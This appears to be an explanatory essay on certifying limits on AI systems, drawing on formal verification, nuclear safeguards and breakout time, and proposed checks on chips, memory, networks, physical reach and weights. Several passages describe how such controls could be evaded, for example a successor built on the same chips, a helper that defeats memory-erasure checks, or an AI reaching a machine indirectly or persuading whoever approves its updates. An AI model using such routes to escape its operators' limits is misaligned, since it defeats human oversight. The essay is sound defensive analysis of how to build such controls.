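Sometimes a verifier can prove a fact about all the states without visiting them one by one. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used software to prove that the RATA circuit follows its rules, and the proof took less than a second on an ordinary desktop computer. This was possible because they had designed the circuit to be simple and the rules to be precise. For example, one rule requires the device to reset whenever software tries to overwrite the record of the latest change. A neural network's weights, by contrast, come from training, which usually does nothing to make them easy to reason about.

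### What can be proved about neural networks

Trying every input is infeasible even for short texts. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^47 possible inputs that are ten items long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier who can only ask the model questions may have to try all of them. To do better, the verifier has to look inside the network or consider a more structured set of inputs.

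Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe such verification as an open problem. In a typical task, a tool gets a network that recognises handwritten digits, a picture of, say, a 7, and a limit on how much each pixel may change. It has to prove that no permitted change will make the network identify the image as a different digit, or find one that does. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so giving up is much better than guessing.

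The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the range of possible results at each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for 7 is higher than the highest possible score for any other digit, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each.

Such a proof covers every permitted variation of the picture, far more than anyone could test one at a time, but it doesn't cover a different picture of a 7. Some tools can also verify a network that controls a machine. CORA, another entrant, can check whether a network driving a car will keep a safe distance for a set time. A proof that it will does cover future conduct, but only if the car moves as the equations predict.

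It is much less clear how to write "will not help anyone build a weapon" as a range of numbers. Developers could make networks easier to verify by limiting how much a change in the input can change the output. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits stop a language model from focusing sharply on the relevant parts of a text, as it must to follow precise procedures.

### The hope for provably safe AI

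The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued for building powerful AI that provably meets requirements set by humans. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggested a way to do this without verifying the most powerful neural networks. People would have the networks discover new methods and write them as ordinary code, then run only the code. If a brilliant scientist invented a better way to steer a rocket, he says, we would ask for a program and check it rather than put the scientist in the rocket.

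In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a human writes a precise specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The human needs only a proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code. Lehmer's readers had the same advantage when they checked his factors. Tegmark reported that AI systems succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts with the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent with Rust and 27 per cent with Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

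*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives some support to this optimism. It reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. An AI that makes things up will waste time, but a separate checker will reject its false proofs unless the checker has a bug. But *PROMISE* (2026) reports that AI-assisted proof writing is still far from working at the scale of large verified systems.

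Even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The specification for a program that sorts a list takes a line or two, but for a program that advises a government, someone would have to define harm precisely enough for a machine to check, and the proof would not reveal a mistake in that definition. The objection by Alfonseca and colleagues also applies here, because the programs easiest to verify may be too limited for the problems people most want a superintelligence to solve.

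Tegmark's proposal also depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. He conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, since cats can't write down any of what they know and humans can write down some of it. If he is wrong, people will be tempted to run the network itself because it can do things that the verified code can't. Either way, someone has to run the network to get the code, and a proof about the code doesn't cover what the network does while writing it.

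## When does a limit today prevent a violation later?

A certificate about a resource needs persistence conditions just as a proof about a program does. Suppose inspectors confirm on Monday that a country has no more than 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that a bomb takes 25. They would like to conclude that the country can't have a bomb by Christmas, but that doesn't follow from Monday's measurement alone. With *V* for the forbidden act, the full argument is:

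> 1. At time *t*, system *S* has no more than *X* of resource *R*.
> 2. Violation *V* needs more than *X* of *R*.
> 3. *S* can't add to its stock of *R* unnoticed.
> 4. *S* can't use anything else in place of *R*.
> 5. No outside party will supply *S* with *R*.
> 6. Nothing *S* makes within the limit, such as a successor system or an invention, can get round it.
>
> Therefore *S* can't do *V* before time *T* unless it first adds to its stock of *R* in a way the verifier can notice.

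Only the first premise is about a single moment. The other five are the persistence conditions because they have to stay true until *T*. Any of them can fail while the certificate remains accurate.

### Testing the premises

Nuclear inspectors have relied on arguments like this for more than fifty years, and have seen several of the premises fail. Sometimes the claim they are checking is false. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much plutonium it had processed, and inspectors then found that the real amount was higher (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Even careful inspectors can miss a diversion, because they don't measure every container precisely. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA accepts a 5 to 10 per cent chance of this happening.

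It can also be hard to estimate how much of the resource a violation needs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb. Baker reports that critics think a bomb could take between an eighth and a half of the IAEA's figures. If the true amount is a quarter, a country that stays just below the limit, at 24 kilograms, already has enough for three bombs. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), countries with nuclear weapons have made warheads with less than the IAEA's figure, while a beginner would probably need all of it or more, because some goes to waste. The amount therefore depends on skill, and an AI that is much better than people at some task might need far less than any estimate based on how people do it.

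A stockpile can grow or move once inspectors stop looking. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. Iran stopped admitting them to the sites American and Israeli aircraft bombed that month. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that by November 2026 inspectors still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium close to bomb grade. The IAEA calls this a "loss of continuity of knowledge". Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that inspectors lose confidence in an inventory when they can't track the material for a long time. The figure may have been right in June 2025, but nobody can use it to work out what Iran has now.

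A party may also be able to make up for a shortage of one resource with another. To make bomb material, a country spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 from less than 5 per cent, typical of power station fuel, to about 90 per cent. The time this takes depends on how many centrifuges the country has, how much gas it starts with and how enriched that gas already is. *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (Defense One, 2020) points out that a country with fewer centrifuges and a larger stockpile can be just as close to a bomb. Better centrifuges can also make up for having fewer. *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (Levite, 2021) reports that Iran had deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges that could enrich uranium three to five times faster than before. If that is true of each machine, a thousand of them do the work of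 three to five thousand old ones, and an inspector who only counted machines would miss the difference. Similarly, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that a cap on the computing power used for training wouldn't stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better data and algorithms.

The argument needs a separate premise about outside suppliers because a delivery can be sudden. A country that makes its own uranium gets closer to a bomb gradually, but one that buys it could go from well below the limit to well above it in a day, and inspectors who noticed the next morning would be too late. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Baker describes this as the deal's only new monitoring mechanism. Earlier inspectors had no such channel and missed South Korea's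 purchases abroad for a weapons programme. An AI's outside supplier could be a company that rents out chips or an employee with a memory stick.

### Successors and inventions

Unlike uranium, an AI under a cap might design a more capable successor. Suppose an AI runs on 1,000 chips in a building without a network connection. Its operators ask it how to train models more efficiently, and they use its answer to build a successor that can do *V* on the same chips. Inspectors would count 1,000 chips before and after, so the count wouldn't reveal the new capability.

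Patell and Guest consider a remedy in which each system helps build a successor only if the successor will keep the same restriction, including the rule about successors. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and it would also create new dangers. It would make it harder for people to change an AI's goals after discovering a mistake, and a method for making an AI's principles permanent could be used to make bad ones permanent. The remedy is also a promise of restraint that every generation of the AI would have to keep.

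An invention may be even harder to contain, because people can use it without the AI. Suppose the AI in the building finds a cheap way to produce proteins for medicines, and a chemist elsewhere adapts it to produce toxins. The AI has stayed within every limit. Patell and Guest conclude that a guarantee might have to cover every technology the AI contributes to, which could prevent the AI from doing much of the research people wanted it to do.

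### How early a warning has to come

Even if all six premises hold, *S* can do *V* by openly adding to its stock, so the verifier has to notice early enough to stop it. Breakout time, *B*, is how long a limited party, starting with what it is allowed to have, needs to become able to do the forbidden act.

Suppose the party starts cheating just after an inspection. The next inspection comes after an interval *I*. The inspectors then need time *d* to analyse what they found, and whoever enforces the limit needs time *r* to respond. The limit gives usable warning only if:

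> *I* + *d* + *r* < *B*

If breakout takes 12 months, inspections happen every 3, analysis takes 1 and a response takes 4, the response is complete within 8 months, with 4 to spare. The inspectors could wait almost 7 months between visits. If breakout took only 6 months, they would have to come more than once a month. If it took 5, no inspection schedule would be frequent enough, because analysis and response alone take 5 months. The enforcers would then need a tighter cap, quicker analysis or a response prepared in advance.

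The IAEA plans its routine inspections in much the same way. It visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a diversion before anyone could finish a weapon. Baker notes that critics think these intervals are out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the IAEA chose the intervals.

The inequality assumes that an inspection always finds the violation. If each inspection has only a 90 per cent chance of finding it, it helps to have more than one while there is still time to respond. In the 12-month example, inspections after 3 and 6 months would both be early enough, and the chance that both miss the violation is 1 per cent if the misses are independent. The misses may well be correlated, because a trick that fools the inspectors the first time will probably still work the second time.

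The response time depends on the kind of response. Levite judges that a year's warning gives diplomacy an adequate opportunity, but that diplomacy is much less likely to succeed in three months. The response time also depends on how an agreement works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares rules that chips enforce themselves with agreements that only verify what the chips are doing. If one side breaks a verification-only agreement, the other can respond at once by abandoning it too. Restrictions built into the chips could slow the response, because a cheater may have spent years secretly learning to get round them, while the honest side has to start from scratch on its own chips.

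Breakout times for AI are mostly guesses. According to Finke, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. He uses these figures to choose a notice period for leaving an agreement, but they also suggest a rough *B* for a party that has the chips but no building to put them in. A party that already had both would need much less time.

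Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development but keep adding chips. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need only 5.74, because it has far more chips, although neither side's AI has improved. If detection and response took 8 months, as in the example, they would have become too slow to stop it from catching up before the two years were over. If the country that is behind had as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start. Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of what any country can do.

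### The Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal decided how tight Iran's limits should be using breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says the governments negotiating with Iran wanted to make breakout more difficult and less attractive, because they couldn't realistically make it impossible. The American negotiators had instructions to raise breakout time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

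Before the talks, Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. It also had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, a level that takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb grade. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), the deal let Iran install 6,104 centrifuges, all of its oldest design, and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of gas, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The deal limited both the number and quality of the centrifuges and both the size and enrichment of the stockpile, so Iran could not make up for a limit on one by increasing another.

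The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the most recent estimates of what followed.

| When | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| While Iran kept to the 2015 limits | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
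| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| December 2020 | 3–4 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Congressional Research Service |

With the illustrative four-month response time, the warning was useful in 2018 but probably useless by the end of 2020. By 2022, even daily inspections would have left only a few days to act.

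The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026 but broke down years earlier. They would have given less and less warning even if everyone had kept to the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that breakout time would fall to three weeks within 16 years, as the deal allowed Iran more and better centrifuges.

US officials estimated that going back to the old limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to 12 months, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Levite argued in 2021 that Iran should store its advanced centrifuges in another country and disable or convert the plants built for them. That would have slowed Iran down but, as he says, no agreement could erase its engineers' knowledge.

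The one-year estimate covered only declared sites, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to produce bomb material at secret ones. It also left out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, which former US officials put at about a year. That extra time gives other countries longer to respond, but weapon work is easier to hide than running a hall full of centrifuges.

A short breakout time doesn't mean that a violation is coming. In 2025 US intelligence still assessed that Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon, although it could have had the material for one within days. By then the limits no longer held Iran back, and other countries depended on Iran's own reasons for restraint. In a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, Iran repeated that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". Inspectors still couldn't check its stockpile, so no certified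 limit backed this promise.

### Iraq and the nuclear record

Iran told inspectors before it exceeded the limits, but Iraq hid its weapons programme. Before 1991, Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, yet it ran the programme in buildings next to the ones it had declared. The programme came close to success, and outsiders discovered it only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

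The inspectors may have been right about every building they checked, but their agreement covered only nuclear material at declared sites, so their certificates did not cover anything else Iraq had. Baker lists several reasons why experts think the negotiators left this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most countries would find it too hard to build a complete system for producing bomb material, and believed governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

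Governments changed their minds after Iraq. Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, under which they declare more sites and inspectors can visit undeclared ones. Baker compares the records of these and other systems:

| System | Known record up to 2023 |
|---|---|
| IAEA inspections of declared sites only | Missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| The same inspections with an Additional Protocol | No known major failure; detected undeclared activity in Iran |
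| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties with on-site inspections | No known major failure; the US accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile |
| Worldwide sensors for detecting nuclear tests | No known major failure; detected all six North Korean tests |

The good records are encouraging, but they come from very few attempts to cheat. Baker calls the Additional Protocols nearly untested against secret weapons programmes, and a programme that was never detected wouldn't appear in the table. The IAEA also depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, because it has no thorough way of its own to find hidden sites. A country can also leave a treaty without cheating. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty several years before it acquired nuclear weapons.

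Baker is cautiously optimistic that similar methods could work for AI, at least for rules about training on thousands of specialised chips. Few companies make such chips, which should make them easier to track than uranium. But centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody can copy uranium, so if someone steals five kilograms, the owner has five kilograms less, and inspectors can detect the loss by weighing the stock. The thief would still need another twenty kilograms to build a bomb. Someone who copies an AI model's weights gets the whole model at once, and the owner's file doesn't change. Counting the known copies wouldn't reveal the theft, and deleting one wouldn't show that there were no others.

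Chips are more like centrifuges, because they can't be copied, inspectors can count them, and a party with more of them can work faster. A finished set of weights is more like Iran's 20 per cent uranium, because somebody has already done most of the work. A party that obtains the weights can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model, so its breakout time could fall from months to the time it takes to copy a file. A limit on weights therefore has to stop the first copy from getting out. After that, only the supply of chips limits the model's use.

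## How can caps on compute, memory, network access and physical reach be certified?

To certify a cap on compute, inspectors have to find the chips, which mostly requires getting access, and then work out what those chips have been doing. The second task is harder, because a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

### Finding the chips

A developer might claim to have no more than 10,000 AI chips, all in one building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start checking claims like this immediately. They would visit the building, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to let the inspectors in.

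In a large data centre, inspectors could save time by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If the inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips have been moved, the chance is 26 per cent. Sampling therefore detects large diversions much more reliably than small ones. The serial numbers must also be hard to fake, so that the developer can't show the same chip twice.

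A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a message signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The developer may prefer this method because it needs no visitors and reveals only a rough location. But anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else, and according to the catalogue, chips will probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

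The catalogue recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a violator might not need a large data centre.

### Accounting for what the chips did

Counting chips is sometimes enough to certify a cap on compute. If a chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, 1,000 of them can do at most 2.6 × 10^24 in 30 days, so they can't exceed a cap of 10^25 operations in that time, whatever their owner does with them. But 10,000 chips could do 2.6 × 10^25, so inspectors would have to show that the chips spent much of the month on something else.

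In compute accounting, the developer records what each chip did, and inspectors check whether the hours left unexplained would be enough for a violation. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Reaching a cap of 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 million, even with every chip at full speed. If the inspectors can account for 4.5 million chip-hours, only 2.7 million remain, which is too few. But the developer could spread one training run over the spare hours of several months, so the inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours over the whole period of the agreement.

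Inspectors can check the record by repeating random stretches of the declared work on their own computers. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results that it never computed, so the inspectors would need further tests to catch fakes. They also need a place to repeat the work where nobody can steal the developer's model and the developer can't tamper with their machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the computers while the developer guards the room around them and controls what leaves it, which might be only a "yes" or "no".

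Re-running declared work can't reveal undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could cover both. Each layer is a set of related methods that could in principle check a whole agreement on its own, so the others may still work if one has a fault.

| Layer | What the verifier would use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | Present chips may not be secure enough |
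| Network taps | Samples of the data that passes between chips | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use, together with re-running | The measurements are imprecise, and some of the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Violators may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between what staff say | Some people lie well |
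| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layer inside the chip could give the most detail. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which model. This applies attestation to a computation instead of a program in memory. It could be combined with Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model without exposing either side's secrets.

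Trusted hardware has a mixed history of security, so a verifier shouldn't treat a signed record as conclusive. Flaws built into a chip are also expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate sensors avoid some of this expense because engineers can attach them to existing chips. They might show that the declared work took suspiciously long, that the chips used more power than the work needed, or that the pattern of power use didn't match it. Researchers have begun to test the idea on real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings from Nvidia H200 chips that includes bursts of training hidden inside declared work for users. According to the catalogue, telling such activities apart by power use will be difficult if a government is trying to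 disguise them. It would be easier if the inspectors could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like on those machines.

Even good sensors leave a margin of error. If inspectors can account for a data centre's computation only to within 5 per cent, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for something else. That may not matter if the forbidden act needs 50,000 chips, but it does if 4,000 are enough. To make the error as small as possible, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

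The three verification layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might report a violation or reveal it in an interview. These teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, and if an AI breaks a limit by itself, there are no human participants to interview. Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems doing engineering work could be trained to report violations, but the verifier would then have to trust the kind of system it wanted to limit.

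### Chips that enforce a rule

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine several of these checks in one device and could stop a violation as well as detect it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

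For a cap on training, each guarantee processor would track how much of the work its own chip did. The processors would then exchange signed messages, add up the total and issue a single statement that the developer trained the model with fewer than *X* operations. The verifier wouldn't learn the exact number or anything about the model's design. If the owner or the parties to an agreement had chosen to enforce the cap, the processors could also block further training once the total reached *X*.

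The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it had a current licence or a recent software update. Petrie and colleagues give three months as a possible interval between updates. An ordinary chip keeps working after inspectors lose track of it, but a smuggled flexHEG chip would stop within three months even if the verifier never found it, provided that the enclosure held and nobody supplied the update.

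Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early ones to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. Governments could trust the device only if its design were open to everyone and they monitored the factories that make it. The enclosure would also have to withstand attacks by states. The catalogue estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That seems quick for hardware that has to resist a determined government, and the estimate excludes the time needed to fit it to millions of chips.

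Someone also has to set the rules. This could be the chip's owner, or a group of states that must agree on every change. If people are limiting an AI inside their own data centre, having the owner set the rules would be enough, as long as the AI couldn't persuade or impersonate the person who approves updates.

### Filling a memory to prove that it is empty

A cap on memory could stop an AI from keeping notes or hidden programs from one task to the next. To certify it, the verifier needs to establish that, at a given time, a device holds only what the verifier has put there. The device can't prove this by reporting its contents, because a hidden program could omit itself from the report. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by leaving no room for a hidden program.

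Suppose a device has 1,000 blocks of memory. The verifier fills them with 1,000 blocks of random data, then asks for one at random, say block 417. If the device has stored everything, it can send that block back. If it is hiding a program that takes up 100 blocks, it has room for only 900 of the verifier's. It can't compress them to make space, because random data has no patterns to exploit. The device therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being able to answer each request, and it will eventually fail if the verifier keeps asking.

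| Blocks the device keeps for a hidden program | Chance of answering one question | Questions needed to cut the chance of cheating below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 10 |
| 100 | 90% | 66 |
| 10 | 99% | 688 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 6,905 |

The smaller a hidden program is, the more questions it takes to rule out. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory that may contain 6 kilobytes of malware. Reducing the chance of undetected cheating to one in a thousand would take 112 questions.

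The method works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, because an extra memory chip would leave room for the program. The verifier also has to know which device is answering, perhaps by looking at it. Even then, the device can't erase everything, because the few hundred or few thousand bytes of software that carry out the erasure have to stay in memory while they run.

### Outside help

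The device could also cheat with the help of a second computer. It forwards the verifier's 1,000 blocks to the helper and keeps its hidden program. When the verifier asks for block 417, the device gets it from the helper and passes it on. So most designers of these protocols assumed that the device could communicate only with the verifier.

A wireless device is hard to isolate. One method, from the first such protocol in 2010, is to jam the radio signals of every other device nearby. But Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, points out that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, is another option, but an awkward one if the verifier has thousands of sensors to check.

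Trujillo-Rasua proposed requiring only that the helper be some distance from the device. If the helper is a kilometre away, a signal takes almost seven microseconds to make the round trip, so the helper is too late if the verifier accepts only answers that arrive within one microsecond. He proved, in a standard mathematical model of attackers, that a working protocol exists for any minimum distance greater than zero, but that none exists when the distance is zero.

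That proof didn't show how likely a cheating device was to go undetected. Bursuc and colleagues supplied those figures for three new protocols. They assume that the distant helper has unlimited memory and computing power and can exchange messages with the device before every question, but not in the short interval between a question and its answer. They prove that the helper gains nothing by changing what the device stores after each question. The verifier picks every question independently, so whatever stored data gives the device its best chance on one question also gives it its best chance on the next.

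In one of the three protocols, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, as in the example. In the other two, it sends a short starting value from which the device calculates all the data. This saves a lot of communication, but a cheating device could keep the starting value and recalculate any block it had thrown away. Both protocols prevent this by making each block depend on many earlier ones. If enough blocks are missing, recovering one takes a long series of calculations, and the device runs out of time.

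In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. For the three protocols that allow for a distant helper, they used 71 questions, which gives a device that has filled less than 90 per cent of the memory a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The table gives each device's results with the fastest settings.

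| Protocol | Slowest device, 2 KB | Middle device, 2 KB | Fastest device, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends all the data, distant helper allowed | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Device calculates the data, distant helper allowed (faster version) | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |
| Device calculates the data, device must be isolated (2011 design) | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |

No protocol was best on every device, because some devices were better at calculating and others at receiving data. The quickest protocol on the fastest device took 1.3 seconds, but it guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

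These results show that the protocols can run on cheap hardware, but they fall short of a working certificate. The devices had between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory, and the experiments erased 2 to 8 kilobytes. Gil-Pons and colleagues think erasing everything could take several minutes on the slower devices. The Bluetooth link was also far too slow to rule out a helper. Excluding the time spent filling the memory, the faster of the protocols in which the device calculates the data took 66 to 93 milliseconds per question. A radio signal can travel almost 20,000 kilometres in 66 milliseconds. To exclude helpers outside the room, a verifier would need a much faster connection, like those engineers have built for other timing checks.

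The computers that run large AI models would need a far bigger version of this test. Sending a terabyte of random data over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, which is bearable. But a gigabyte is enough for a small AI model or a great many notes, and it is only a thousandth of a terabyte. By the arithmetic in the first table, a verifier would need to ask almost 7,000 questions to be confident that the machine wasn't hiding that much.

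The check also erases whatever the machine was working on, so it is most useful between tasks, when the operators could clear the memory and reload only files they have approved. An AI checked this way every night would have to store any plans elsewhere to keep them. As with other checks made before use, the proof would not cover what the AI wrote to memory the next morning.

### Cutting or narrowing a connection

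A certificate about network access may claim that a group of computers has no outside connection, or that its connection carries no more than a certain amount of data per second. To check that there is no outside connection, inspectors follow the cables, remove wireless equipment and test whether a signal gets through. Baker and colleagues write that guards at a site with valuable secrets may also have to put the computers in a large Faraday cage, search people for storage devices as they leave and make sure that the screens show only what they should. All of this is possible today, although it would make the site inconvenient to work in.

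Many AI systems are useful only if they can communicate with the outside, so a narrow link may be more practical than none. A narrow link can also enforce a cap on compute. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, and its outside link carries one megabyte a second. The link could easily carry text for thousands of users. A full set of adjustments would be 200 gigabytes and take more than two days to send, and training needs many thousands of these sets.

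The catalogue suggests putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow one to everything else. Each group could run a model, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large one together. This is one of the more promising methods for the near future because inspectors wouldn't need to see any code and, according to the catalogue, minor changes to existing equipment would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits on both connection speed and delay. The cap would weaken if developers found ways to train with much less communication, which researchers are trying to do.

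To find out what passes through a link, the verifier can install a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives an outline design for one that would sit on every connection into and out of a data centre. It would work roughly like this:

1. The gateway captures each piece of traffic, records the time and calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if the traffic did.
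2. The verifier later picks some of the records and asks the developer to explain them.
3. The developer shows that its declared work would have produced traffic with those hashes.

If the developer can do this for whatever the verifier picks, that is good evidence that the developer isn't hiding other work that uses the connection. The gateway doesn't test whether the declared work is allowed, and it could miss a computation that never sends anything out of the data centre. Taps between individual chips would detect more, but Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced and secret hardware to fit them.

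Both sides have to trust the tap. The developer will worry that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the verifier will worry that the developer has altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest using a simple, public design that both sides examine. The two sides could then scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap can't be used to check its content unless someone hands over the key.

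### Listing what a system can operate

An AI has physical reach if it can make something happen outside its computer, for example by moving a robot arm, ordering chemicals or getting a person to do something. The claim to certify is that at time *t* the system can use only the machines, accounts and permissions on a list. Organisations already keep registers of their equipment and user accounts, so inspectors could begin with those.

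Inspectors could list what the AI can reach in two separate ways. For the first list, they would record every password, key and connected program the AI can use. For the second, they would record who controls each laboratory machine, door lock and bank account. If the second list showed the AI controlling a machine that was missing from the first, someone would have to explain the discrepancy. The inspectors could then try some forbidden actions from the AI's own account to check that they fail.

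Suppose an AI in a laboratory has no permission to use the machine that makes DNA, but it can edit a spreadsheet of orders. A technician's program sends every order in it to the machine overnight. Neither the AI's permissions nor the machine's list of users would reveal the connection. Inspectors have to ask what each permission lets the AI change, what that change can affect in turn, and so on until they find nothing new. If the AI can create accounts or grant permissions, they will never finish, so the operators should remove those powers first. Money causes a similar problem, since an AI with a few hundred dollars can hire someone to do physical work for an afternoon. A spending limit is easier to check than a list of everything the money could buy.

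Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its design, sometimes during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres to find concealed chips, and this could also reveal undeclared machinery. People are harder to inspect, because an inventory of an AI's physical reach can list everyone who reads what it writes but not everything it might talk them into doing. The inventory therefore depends much more than a count of chips does on how many routes the inspectors can think of, and it goes out of date whenever somebody installs a new program.

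### Keeping custody of weights

Operators might claim that the only copies of a model's weights are the four on certain machines. They can keep a log of every copy and who has access to it, and inspectors can compare the log with the machines. The catalogue suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring the building closely. If that worked, the verifier could watch everything the model was doing, because it couldn't be running anywhere else.

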